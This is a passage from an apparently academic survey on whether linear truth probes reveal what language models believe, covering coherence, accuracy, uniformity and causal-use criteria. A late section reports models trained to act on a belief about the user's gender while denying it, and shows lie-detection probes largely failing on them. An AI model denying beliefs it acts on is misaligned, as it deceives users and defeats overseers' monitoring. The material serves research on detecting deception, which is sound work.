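Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, reach a more favourable conclusion than Schouten and colleagues. They applied all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria to language models, using linear probes on whole activations and on single attention heads, the parallel units of the attention operation in each layer. Accuracy was high in large models, shifting activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, and training the probes on varied data gave directions that worked across domains. Coherence, which they measured with calibrated probes and by testing probes across datasets, was only "moderate". Single heads gave especially encouraging results. They conclude that language models can have belief-like attitudes, at least on some standard philosophical accounts.

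The two studies used different tests and differ over how much coherence is enough. Herrmann and Levinstein treat coherence as a matter of degree, so their criteria don't set a threshold. Perfect coherence can't be the standard, since people have beliefs that aren't perfectly coherent.

The argument from coherence to truth depends less on the size of the inconsistency than on how well it fits each explanation of the probe's readings. A probe that detects truth with some random error might have an incoherence score of 0.1 on pairs of sentences and their negations. A probe that gives confident readings but ignores "not" would score about 0.4. An observed score of 0.1 would be strong evidence against the second explanation, even though the readings are not coherent. By contrast, the median of 0.015 for cities in the study of belief stability is weak evidence, because a probe that ignored the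 premise could do about as well.

Random errors are also easier to tolerate than systematic ones. If irrelevant premises push readings up as often as down, averages over many sentences can still show whether a probe responds to logical relations. The average readings on EntailmentBank show that it does for affirmed premises. But a single reading of 0.8 is weak evidence of what the model believes about a sentence, because a few scrambled words might have changed the reading considerably. The same results can therefore support the claim that a direction is related to truth and undermine treating each reading as a credence.

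The comparison with people excuses only some of these failures. If a string of random letters changed someone's confidence as much as a good reason did, we would doubt that her answers expressed stable beliefs. People's actions also provide plenty of independent evidence that they have beliefs, so we can attribute an inconsistent answer to carelessness. But when coherence is the main evidence that a probe detects truth, each inconsistency weakens that evidence, even if researchers excuse it as normal.

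## Properties other than truth that are equally coherent

A probe could pass every coherence test and still be detecting something other than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein name several candidates: being true at some possible world w, being believed by most Westerners, and being true and easy to verify. Farquhar and colleagues add the beliefs of people the model simulates. Some of these properties obey the Boolean laws exactly, so no coherence test could distinguish them from truth, while others obey the laws only on the kinds of sentence researchers usually test.

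### Worlds, stories and characters

A possible world is a complete way things could have been, so each world corresponds to one row of the truth table. A probe that detected "true at world w" would therefore be coherent for any world w, although a language model has no obvious reason to represent most of these worlds.

"True in this story" is a more realistic candidate, because a model that continues a Sherlock Holmes story has to keep track of what is true in it. This property obeys all the laws on questions that the story settles, but no story settles whether the number of hairs on Holmes's head is even. Neither "the number is even" nor "the number is not even" is true in the story, although "the number is even or it is not" must be. A probe that detected truth in the story would therefore give these three statements 0, 0 and 1, which breaks the rules for "not" and "or". It would be fully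 coherent only if the model in effect represented one complete world that fits the story.

A character's beliefs can be as coherent as the truth. If a character is perfectly consistent and has a view on everything, the sentences she believes are exactly those true at some possible world, so a probe that detected her beliefs would be coherent however many of them were false. If she had no opinion about a sentence, such as one about Holmes's hair, a yes/no probe for her beliefs would give 0 to both the sentence and its negation, and so fail the negation test. A probe for her credences needn't fail, because she can give each a probability of 0.5. If her credences are coherent, a probe that outputs them would be as coherent as one that detected truth, even if she were unsure about most things.

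### What most people believe

Majority belief can break the laws even if each person's beliefs obey them. Suppose three people have consistent views about two popular misconceptions, A ("Bats are blind") and B ("Goldfish forget everything within seconds"). In the table, 1 means the person believes the sentence.

| | A | B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
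| Cal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Share who believe it | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Suppose two of three people believe A and two believe B, but only one believes both. A probe that detected majority belief would accept A and B separately but reject "A and B", which no coherent labelling allows. List and Pettit's work on how groups can combine their members' judgements starts from cases like this. Testing only whether the probe accepts exactly one of A and "not A" would miss the problem, because if an odd number of people each have a view on A, a majority always accepts exactly one of the two.

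The share of people who believe a sentence is more coherent than the majority verdict. In the example, the shares for "A and B" and "A or B" add up to 4/3, as do the shares for A and B. The two sums are always equal if each person is consistent and has a view on every sentence. Each person's beliefs then match one row of the truth table, so the share who believe a sentence is the probability that a randomly chosen person's row makes it true.

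A probe that measured the share of people who believe a sentence would therefore satisfy the laws of probability in this idealised population. Real people are less consistent, so the shares measured among them would break the laws to some degree. But if researchers test a probe's probabilities rather than its yes/no readings, they can't rely on sentences joined by "and" to reveal that it is detecting popularity.

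### Claims that are hard to check or uncertain

The property "true and easy to verify" breaks the rule for "not". Nobody can find out whether Julius Caesar sneezed on his tenth birthday, so a probe that detected this property would give 0 to both "Caesar sneezed on his tenth birthday" and its negation. It would also break the rule for "or", because it would give 1 to the claim that he either sneezed or didn't, which logic alone verifies. The property follows the rule for "and", since a claim with two easily verified parts is itself easy to verify.

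Acceptance by the scientific community, another of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, fails in the same way on open questions. Scientists as a group accept neither the claim that string theory correctly describes quantum gravity nor its negation.

"Probable enough" breaks the rule for "and". Suppose a probe accepts sentences to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.9 and rejects the rest. If two independent sentences each have a probability of 0.92, the probe accepts both but rejects their conjunction, which has a probability of 0.92 × 0.92, or about 0.85. The conjunction of nine such sentences is more likely to be false than true.

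Lowering the threshold for a "yes" reading to 0.5 doesn't prevent incoherence. Two independent sentences with a probability of 0.7 each pass, but their conjunction, at 0.49, does not. A probe that measured a model's credences perfectly would therefore still give incoherent yes/no readings on uncertain sentences. Researchers who test coherence on such sentences need to use the probabilities themselves, or they may reject a probe for incoherence that the threshold introduced.

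### Why settled facts hide the differences

Even properties that can violate the laws of logic, such as being believed by most people, would pass a coherence test on the data that researchers normally use. Suppose that 95 percent of people believe each true sentence in a test set and 5 percent believe each false one. Only 5 percent do not believe a given true sentence, so at least 90 percent believe both of any two true sentences. Similarly, at most 10 percent believe that either of two false sentences is true. The majority is then right about every conjunction and disjunction of two sentences, so majority belief is as coherent as truth on this test set.

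The same holds for the other properties. If every sentence in the set is easy to verify, "true and easy to verify" applies to the same sentences as "true". If the model gives every true sentence a probability of at least 0.99, the conjunction of any two true sentences has a probability of at least 0.98, which is above the threshold of 0.9.

Most of the experiments on "and" and "or" used sentences of this kind, so their results can't count against a property that matches truth on every sentence tested. For each property, the next table lists sentences that would distinguish it from truth by making its yes/no readings incoherent.

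| Property | Sentences that would expose it |
|---|---|
| Most people believe it | Two claims that narrow majorities of partly different people believe, joined with "and" |
| It is true and easy to verify | A clear-cut claim that nobody can check, and its negation |
| Scientists accept it | An open scientific question, and its negation |
| It has a probability of at least 0.9 | Two independent claims just above 0.9, joined with "and" |
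| It is true at world w, or a consistent character with a view on everything believes it | None |

These tests need no labels, so researchers can use some of the claims that Herrmann and Levinstein exclude from tests of accuracy, such as "climate change will cause a global economic recession by 2050". A probe that detects scientific acceptance should give low readings for both this claim and its negation, whereas a probe that detects the model's credence should give two readings that add up to 1.

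To exclude the properties in the last row, researchers need sentences whose truth values they already know.

### An identity that holds for any property

Levinstein and Herrmann, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, support their objection with an identity. For any sentence x and any property P,

Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not x or not P(x)) = 1.

To derive it, let A be the claim that x is true and has property P. A is false exactly when x is false or lacks P, so the second term is the probability of "not A", and the probabilities of a claim and its negation add to 1. A similar identity holds for "x or P(x)". They conclude that a probe trained for negation consistency could find "true and commonly believed" instead of truth.

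The identity is correct, but it doesn't show that a probe for "true and commonly believed" would pass an ordinary negation test, in which researchers run the probe on the sentence "not x". If the probe detects the same property there, it gives the probability that "not x" is true and commonly believed, which is not the second term of the identity.

Suppose a statement x has a 0.9 probability of being true and, independently, a 0.6 probability of being easy to verify. Checking x also settles "not x", so either both are easy to verify or neither is.

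| How the probe treats "not x" | Reading for x | Reading for "not x" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the denial of the whole condition | 0.54 | 0.46 | 1 |
| By applying the same condition to "not x" | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.60 |

In the second row, the sum is always the probability that x is easy to verify. For "true and commonly believed", it is the probability that most people are right about x. These sums are close to 1 only if nearly every test sentence is easy to verify, in the first case, or is one that most people get right, in the second. Such sentences are again settled facts.

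The identity describes a probe's readings only if the probe treats "not x" as the denial of the whole condition. Contrast-consistent search can produce such a probe because it rewards opposite readings, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that any yes/no feature of the question can satisfy its objective. An untrained probe could also behave this way if the model applied the property to atomic sentences first and then combined the results using the truth tables. The sentence about Caesar's sneeze would get 0 because nobody can verify it, and its negation would then get 1. Similarly, people conclude that there is no 9:15 train if a railway timetable doesn't list one.

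If a model combines a property logically, that property is equivalent to truth in the world where exactly the atomic sentences with the property are true. Such a rival to truth matters in practice only if there is some reason for a model to both compute it and combine it logically. It is hard to see why a model would do this for "true and easy to verify". There is much more reason for it to do so for the beliefs of a person whose writing it is predicting.

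### The beliefs of simulated people

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a future method could find a model's knowledge by requiring more than negation consistency, because they expect powerful models to simulate what other people believe. A feature that represents a person's beliefs should have the same consistency properties as one that represents knowledge, so further consistency requirements would not exclude it. They also cite Huben, who suggested in 2022 that a model's ability to play roles could give it many truth-like features.

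One reply is that such features may exist but will be few, so researchers could list them and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this reply to a 2022 post by Burns. They disagree because language models can represent a great many features, and because representing superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people would help the models predict internet text.

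Features that represent a group's beliefs are less likely to be coherent than those that represent an individual's. A political group's beliefs are a kind of majority opinion, so the group can accept two claims but reject their conjunction, and it has no view on many questions. Individuals aren't perfectly consistent either. To predict what a flat-earther will write next, a model may need to represent the contradictions in his views as well as the views. Exact coherence is most likely for the beliefs of idealised characters, such as the well-informed author of a textbook.

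The number of such features may also matter less than how they differ from truth. Researchers could exclude a feature for the beliefs of flat-earthers with a single labelled sentence about the shape of the earth. Excluding a thousand features like this would take at most a thousand labelled sentences, and far fewer if the groups shared some errors. But a feature for the beliefs of a well-informed expert would be as hard to exclude as one for scientific acceptance, since nobody can confidently label the sentences that experts get wrong. Having only a few features to exclude would not help if one of them were of this kind.

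### How models keep a belief apart from the facts

Psychologists test whether children understand false beliefs with stories like that of Maxi, who leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard. While he is away, someone moves it to a green one. To follow the story, a reader has to remember both where the chocolate is and where Maxi thinks it is.

Language models seem to represent both. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment that used stories of this type with Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Linear probes on the models' attention heads could decode the character's belief and the actual state separately. Shifting the activations along the probes' directions changed how the models performed on tasks about other people's beliefs, including tasks the probes had not been trained on. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports similar results for models that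 also process images or video, including attention heads that distinguish true and false beliefs from both points of view.

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out how a model retrieves a character's belief. As it reads the story, the model gives each character, object and state a marker based on its order of appearance, and stores the three markers together at the word for the state. When asked what a character believes about an object, the model uses the character and object to find the marker for the matching state, then uses that marker to retrieve the word for the state. If the text specifies that one character can see another, the model generates another marker, which it uses to look up what the observed character did and update the observer's belief.

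Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how models keep beliefs separate from facts. They used texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A capable model continues "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". When models had to work out a character's belief from what the character could see, three models with about 3 billion parameters did not do so reliably, but three with 7 billion succeeded.

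They first searched for a small part of the activation that controls the colour in the answer. Copying this part from a text about a red cup into one about a blue cup changed the answer to "red". They found one such part using only questions about beliefs and another using only questions about reality. Across three models, each part had 87 to 95 percent of its usual effect on answers to the other type of question. The models therefore seem to store the colour in the same form whether it comes from a belief or from reality.

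A different part of the activation, at the last word of the question, determines which of the two colours the model retrieves. Steele and colleagues replaced this part with one from a text about another object in another colour. Inserting the part from a text about a belief made the model answer with the colour Anna believed the cup to be, even when it would otherwise have given the true colour. This substitution and its reverse worked in every case, and the model never gave the colour from the other text. Removing the part that selects beliefs from OLMo-2-7B reduced the share of correct answers about beliefs from 96 percent to zero.

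These results make Farquhar and colleagues' argument more plausible. If models use the same storage for a character's beliefs and for facts, they may also use the same mechanism to combine them. The character's beliefs would then be about as coherent as the model's representation of truth. In a companion paper, Steele and colleagues report that the same arrangement handles counterfactual, fictional and temporal contexts. If so, "true in this story" and "true in a world the text describes" would be properties that models actually compute.

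But none of these experiments tests whether the represented beliefs are coherent under "not", "and" and "or". Steele and colleagues ask only for a single colour, or sometimes a material. A direct test would be to train one probe for what Anna believes and another for what is true, then compare how they handle compound sentences. The researchers take no position on whether the mechanism they found meets Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief.

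When a question mentioned neither Anna nor reality, as in "The cup is", the models gave the true colour 75 to 100 percent of the time. A probe on an isolated sentence such as "Paris is in France" may therefore be fairly unlikely to pick up a character's beliefs instead of truth. The risk seems greater if the text describes someone's views or asks the model to play a role.

### Truth probes when the model plays a role

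A long conversation can change a truth probe's readings. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) replayed existing role-play conversations to a Gemma model, including one about an AI model's consciousness. The model's factuality readings for generic questions stayed roughly the same, but readings for questions related to the conversation could change dramatically. Readings like these could be perfectly coherent, because they might match what is true in another possible world, one like the actual world but with a few facts replaced by claims from the conversation.

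Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found much smaller changes. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin, and tested false statements that people of the time believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". They compared these with other false statements, on the same topics, that people of the time would have rejected. Training the model to answer in character raised the readings for the era's false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average reading for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. The model still identified itself as the character 98 percent of the time.

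A separate probe could distinguish the false statements that the era believed from those it rejected. Its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction, which suggests that the truth probe was not simply detecting what the character would say. (Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to right angles, so this doesn't show that the model has a dedicated representation of the era's beliefs.)

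Other kinds of training had larger effects. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained models on narrowly harmful material, such as bad medical advice, which can make a model behave badly in general. In Llama 3.3 70B, this training raised the readings by 0.28 for statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed their perpetrators.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested whether probes follow the facts or the character when the two conflict. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, which answered each question once as an ordinary assistant and once as a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the hardest version of the test, they placed the true answer and the character's false answer after the same instruction to play the character. A probe that followed the facts would have an AUROC of 1, and one that followed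 the character would have an AUROC of 0.

They also built tests for particular rival properties. One used a description of a person who privately held a false belief, such as 7 × 6 = 13. In another, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction. The instruction was to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two answers compared were the correct "(13)" and the incorrect "[11]". The table shows the AUROC of four probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

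| Probe trained on | True answer against character's answer | Private false belief | Format instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain factual statements | 0.607 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.885 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Statements, plus questions where the instruction demands a false answer | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The second probe mostly followed the facts, which fits the small changes that Sturgeon and colleagues found. The first did much worse, perhaps partly because the format changed. On the same model, Sturgeon and colleagues found that a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance on chat-formatted statements at layers 24 to 30, but had an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56.

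The results in the last column matter most for arguments from coherence. Researchers trained the first two probes on both affirmative and negated statements, so both learned to reverse their readings when "not" appeared. But they nearly always scored the incorrect answer higher when the correct one broke the format instruction. What these probes detect seems to depend heavily on whether an answer follows instructions. Ordinary coherence tests could not reveal this, because their sentences come without instructions.

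The fourth probe, which von Klinski and colleagues designed themselves, gives some support to the reply that researchers can list the properties a probe might mistake for truth. After identifying instruction-following as a possible confusion, they added training examples that separated it from truth, and the problem no longer appeared in their test. The probe did worst on statements about fictional characters, which can be true in the story without being true in reality.

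However, von Klinski and colleagues' results on another model suggest that the list is incomplete. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the three tests for particular rival properties, which covered likelihood, private beliefs and instructions. But when the test compared the true answer with the character's false answer, the probe's AUROC was only 0.171, so it usually ranked the false answer higher. Something other than those three properties must explain that result, and von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably more confounding properties to find.

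## What accuracy, uniformity and causal use add to coherence

A probe that detected the beliefs of a consistent character with a view on everything would pass every coherence test. Herrmann and Levinstein's other criteria can exclude many such characters because they also use evidence from labelled sentences, changes of subject, and a representation's effect on what the model writes.

### Accuracy and misinformed characters

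Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only on questions where the model should have true beliefs. They compare this with interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language, where an interpreter would start with questions such as whether it is raining and leave monetary policy for later. They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, since a model trained on misleading text could reasonably believe falsehoods. They decided against it because reasonableness is much harder to test and true beliefs would do more to explain a model's success.

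Accuracy excludes most fictions and other possible worlds, along with characters who are wrong about settled facts. But an overall score can hide the errors of a character who is wrong about only a few. Suppose a character is right about 980 of 1,000 labelled sentences and wrong about the other 20, which concern the shape of the earth. A probe that follows her beliefs perfectly is 98 percent accurate, while one that detects truth but makes random errors on 5 percent of the sentences is only 95 percent accurate. On the 20 sentences about the earth, however, the first probe gets none right and the second gets about 19. Researchers who suspect that a probe follows a particular character should therefore report its accuracy separately on the sentences she gets wrong.

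Coherence adds little to accuracy on labelled sentences, because a probe that is right about A, B and all their compounds must be coherent on those sentences. Coherence matters for sentences that nobody can label, where it rules out properties such as acceptance by scientists. Together, the two criteria leave only properties that match the settled facts and are coherent about everything else. The beliefs of a well-informed character can meet both criteria. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they do not try to separate truth from what educated people believe.

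### One probe for every subject

Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work on different subjects. If true sentences lay towards one end of a direction for cities and towards the other end for numbers, Herrmann and Levinstein would count that as two methods. The criterion excludes properties tied to one topic, such as whether a sentence states a geographical fact correctly. That property doesn't apply to "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Marks and Tegmark trained probes on comparisons like this one, using both "larger" and "smaller", and tested them on sentences about the meanings of Spanish words. The probes were more than 95 percent accurate in both LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B.

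Poulis and colleagues tried larger changes of task. They trained probes on arithmetic and on sentences about cities, then tested each probe on the other tasks. False sums were off by at most 10, so they were not obviously implausible. The table shows some of the results at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Training statements | Test statements | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52" | Cities: affirmative, negated and joined with "and" | 0.96 (average) |
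| Two operations | Three operations | below 0.65 |
| "Exactly 2" of two cities are in a country | The same kind of claim about five cities | 0.57 |
| Claims about five cities | Claims about five cities | 0.82 |

The first row is good evidence that the probe detects something general. The sums contained no cities and no "not", yet the probe's AUROC on each of the three kinds of city sentence must have been at least 0.88, even if it was perfect on the other two. A probe that detected close association or likelihood would have ranked the negated sentences backwards.

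The other rows show where uniformity breaks down. The probe trained on claims with two cities barely found the information that the activations contained about claims with five. The arithmetic result is harder to interpret because true and false statements with three operations were barely separated along any direction that Poulis and colleagues found. The model may not have worked out the sums, in which case it had not judged the statements true or false and a probe had nothing to detect. Longer statements also differ from shorter ones in ways unrelated to difficulty, and Poulis and colleagues say that they can't rule out an effect of length.

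Truth directions also depend on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth directions for city sentences became almost perpendicular to the ones they had found without a question. Different wordings of the question gave closely aligned directions. With the question added, probes trained on one-step sums had an average AUROC of 1.0 on the city sentences, and probes trained on two-step sums had 0.96. The model is about to answer at the end of such a prompt, so part of this improvement may come from the probe detecting the coming "yes" or "no" rather than an earlier judgement that the model would also make without being asked.

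Poulis and colleagues summarise other recent studies that also found limits. Haller and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge Is Brittle*, corrupted the wording of statements and found truth probes more fragile than earlier work had suggested. Ying and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, proposed that models encode truth at several levels of generality, and found that probes have trouble generalising from one type of truth (empirical, logical or fictional) to another. Bao and colleagues' probes generalised well to negated and compound sentences but less well to questions from broad knowledge tests.

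These failures don't prove that models lack a general truth direction. Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* that probes trained on a single task did not generalize across tasks, but training on more than 40 varied datasets helped them do so. A probe trained on one subject can miss a direction that works for many, just as a probe trained on affirmative sentences can miss one that also works for negated sentences.

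Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement. A model that tracked truth in a different way for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers could not trust a probe on economics after checking it only on cities. Uniformity also does not distinguish truth from the beliefs of a well-informed character, who would be right about Spanish words as well as cities.

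### Changing what the model writes

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) relates probing to a philosophical tradition that explains representation as carrying information, the way smoke carries information about fire. Smoke carries that information even if nobody looks at it. Likewise, a model's activations could contain information about truth that no later layer uses. A probe could read that information accurately, coherently and on every subject, even though the information had no effect on the model's output.

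The criterion of use excludes such cases. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate it with an imagined experiment. A model has to advise someone who is going out in the rain and could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief, because the new advice is worse but makes sense given the changed belief.

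Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three related criteria for deciding whether a model represents a property of its input, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. First, the activations must carry information about the property, which a successful probe demonstrates. Second, the model must use this information, so removing it should make the output worse in an expected way. Third, the activations must be able to misrepresent the property, and correcting them when they do should improve the output. Herrmann and Levinstein equate Harding's information criterion with their accuracy criterion, and largely equate her use criterion with their own. Her list has no counterpart to their coherence and uniformity criteria. They consider her third criterion redundant for belief, since a model that represents truth can always assign the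 wrong truth value. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also leaves out misrepresentation, and objects to defining representation relative to a task.

One of Harding's conditions, which matters for any experiment on use, is that an intervention should leave the model's information about other properties unchanged. Otherwise, researchers who shift an activation towards "false" might also change what it encodes about grammar and attribute the new output to the wrong cause. They can check for this by running probes for other properties before and after the shift.

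### Marks and Tegmark's interventions

Marks and Tegmark tested whether models use a truth direction when judging statements about Spanish words. Each prompt contained two solved examples and a new statement, and ended with "This statement is:". They added the direction to the activations at the end of false statements and subtracted it at the end of true ones. They scaled each direction so that adding it to the average activation for false statements would give the same probe output as the average activation for true statements.

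Let d be the probability of the answer "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". For false statements, the size of the effect is

(d after the shift − d before it) / (d for true statements − d before the shift).

Suppose d is normally 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and the shift raises d for false statements to 0.5. The effect is then 1.1 / 1.4, or about 0.79. An effect of 0 means the shift changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. The next table shows effects for directions from three kinds of training text. "Averages" directions are the difference between the averages for true and false statements (or for likely and unlikely text), and "fitted" directions come from logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe.

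| Training text | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, affirmative and negated | Averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities, affirmative and negated | Fitted | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Averages | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Fitted | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
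| Likely and unlikely endings | Averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Likely and unlikely endings | Fitted | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

The first row supports both uniformity and causal use. Marks and Tegmark used only sentences about cities to find a direction, and shifting the models' activations along it almost completely reversed their judgements about Spanish words.

Probes with similar accuracy can also differ in their causal effects. The two methods gave probes with very similar accuracy on the Spanish sentences, but in the 13B model the fitted directions had much weaker effects. A fitted probe can gain accuracy by correcting for other features that overlap with truth, which turns its weights away from the direction the model uses. An accurate probe may therefore give a poor direction for an intervention, even if the model represents truth.

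The results for text with likely and unlikely endings suggest that a direction can have a large causal effect without representing truth. Probes trained on that text do worse than chance where likely sentences tend to be false, yet the direction computed from its averages had an effect of 0.70 on false statements in the 13B model, more than the direction from number comparisons. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because likelihood and truth are closely correlated on these Spanish sentences, but they list the result among their unanswered questions. Repeating the interventions on negated translations, where that correlation is reversed, would be a harder test.

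The prompt also asked only for a verdict. A direction that prepared the model to write "TRUE" would have large effects on that verdict without influencing other outputs, such as advice about umbrellas. There is some evidence of wider use. Schouten and colleagues changed a probe's reading of a hypothesis by shifting its premise, and Mendozza and Søgaard report that shifts along their probes' directions reliably changed models' behaviour.

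Testing whether a model uses a representation is harder for beliefs than for grammar. If researchers change "people" from plural to singular inside the model, the next word should change from "are" to "is". The expected effect of changing a belief depends on the model's aims, because an honest model and a deceptive one would use the same true belief to write different things. A model that continues a story also uses what it represents about the characters' beliefs. To rule out that a representation is of a character's beliefs, researchers need an output that those beliefs should not influence, such as a plain answer to a question about the real world.

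### Beliefs that models act on but deny

Most tests of truth probes use sentences on which the facts, the model's belief and its answer are likely to agree. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested detectors in cases where a model's answer differs from its belief. They trained 13 Qwen models, each with 27 billion parameters, to act on a belief and deny it when asked. One model treated the user as a woman. It used feminine forms when asked to translate into French a sentence about the user's trip to the bakery, but when asked whether it believed the user was male or female, it claimed to have no information.

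The translation tests whether the model uses the belief, because the output depends on the belief but the request doesn't mention it. On new tasks of this kind, the Qwen 3.5 models trained to treat the user as male or female acted on that belief in 60 percent of cases, and the Qwen 3.6 models did so in 78 percent. Even a model with a firm belief would score below 100 percent, because the tasks made the belief relevant without always requiring it. Cooney and colleagues also looked for the belief in the reasoning the models wrote before answering. They found limited evidence that most earlier models of this type held the beliefs they supposedly lied about, which makes earlier results on those models hard to interpret.

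They then compared detectors on these models and on models that lied because they were prompted to. The table reports medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
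| Probe on a follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first two detectors use activations, while the third uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in the model's output. All three became much less accurate. For the probe on the answer, part of the drop seems to come from a misplaced threshold, since its AUROC of 0.75 means it still tended to rank lies above honest answers.

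Cooney and colleagues also tested untrained models that were only prompted to behave the same way about the user's gender, to find out whether training or the subject of the lies explained the probes' weaker results on the trained models. The follow-up probe did well on the prompted models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so training probably explains its weaker results. The probe on the answer was near chance even with the prompt. These probes therefore seem to track features of particular kinds of lying rather than a general mismatch between what a model says and what it believes.

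The failure of both probes shows that good results on prompted lies are weak evidence about beliefs that come from training. It doesn't show that a coherent truth probe would also fail, because researchers trained these probes to tell honest answers from deceptive ones. A language model that judged the written reasoning did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but partly because Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. They describe this as a form of circularity, because demonstrating that a model holds a hidden belief is already a kind of lie detection. They conclude that detectors might contribute to a wider investigation of a model, but can't yet support high-confidence claims about what it believes.

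### The rival that passes all four tests

No experiment described here has shown that a single probe fully meets all four criteria. If one did, the criteria would exclude most of the rivals to truth:

| Rival property | What would exclude it |
|---|---|
| Close association between words | Coherence: it doesn't reverse when "not" is added |
| Acceptance by scientists | Coherence on open questions |
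| Truth in a story, or a flat-earther's beliefs | Accuracy on facts that the story or the flat-earther gets wrong |
| Correct recall of geographical facts | Uniformity |
| Information about truth that the model ignores | Use |
| The beliefs of a consistent, well-informed author | None of the four |

Representing the last property could help a model predict text. If tracking truth helps, as it did for the small model of Ravfogel and colleagues, then working out whether an author is reliable, and what a reliable author would say next, should help too. A reliable author is right about settled facts on every subject, and her beliefs affect much of what the model writes. If she also has coherent credences about everything else, a probe for her beliefs would pass every test.

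It is easier to rule out that a probe tracks the beliefs of a particular text's author. If several false statements come before "Paris is in France", the author looks unreliable, so a probe for what she would say should give a lower reading, but a probe for truth should not. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs should be within a conversation, but a reading that fell whenever the author made mistakes would be a poor measure of what the model believes about Paris. This test can't rule out that the probe tracks the beliefs of an idealised author, because those beliefs don't depend on the text.

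One can argue that the idealised author's beliefs are the model's own beliefs. The model has to infer her beliefs from its own information, so it can't attribute to her any knowledge it lacks. If it also uses the resulting representation whenever it answers questions, gives advice or solves problems, that representation does everything a belief would do. Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria fit this view well, because they concern how fruitfully a representation can play the role of belief and require nothing more.

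The opposing argument is that someone can represent an expert's opinion without sharing it. A student who rejects a theory can still predict what the textbook says and use this to pass an exam, but her own view will guide what she does elsewhere. The models that Cooney and colleagues trained are an example. A request to translate a sentence about a bakery doesn't reveal the user's gender, so a well-informed author would have no firm opinion about it. The model still acts as if the user is a woman. A probe for the author's beliefs would give a reading near 0.5 and miss the belief that determines the translation.

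The first argument is therefore right about some possible models and wrong about others. Researchers could test which kind a given model is by finding claims on which the model's own information conflicts with expert opinion, then shifting its representation of the expert's view to see which outputs change. If advice, translations and plain answers all change accordingly, there is little reason to think the model has a separate belief. If only text written in an expert's voice does, the model's own belief must be represented elsewhere.
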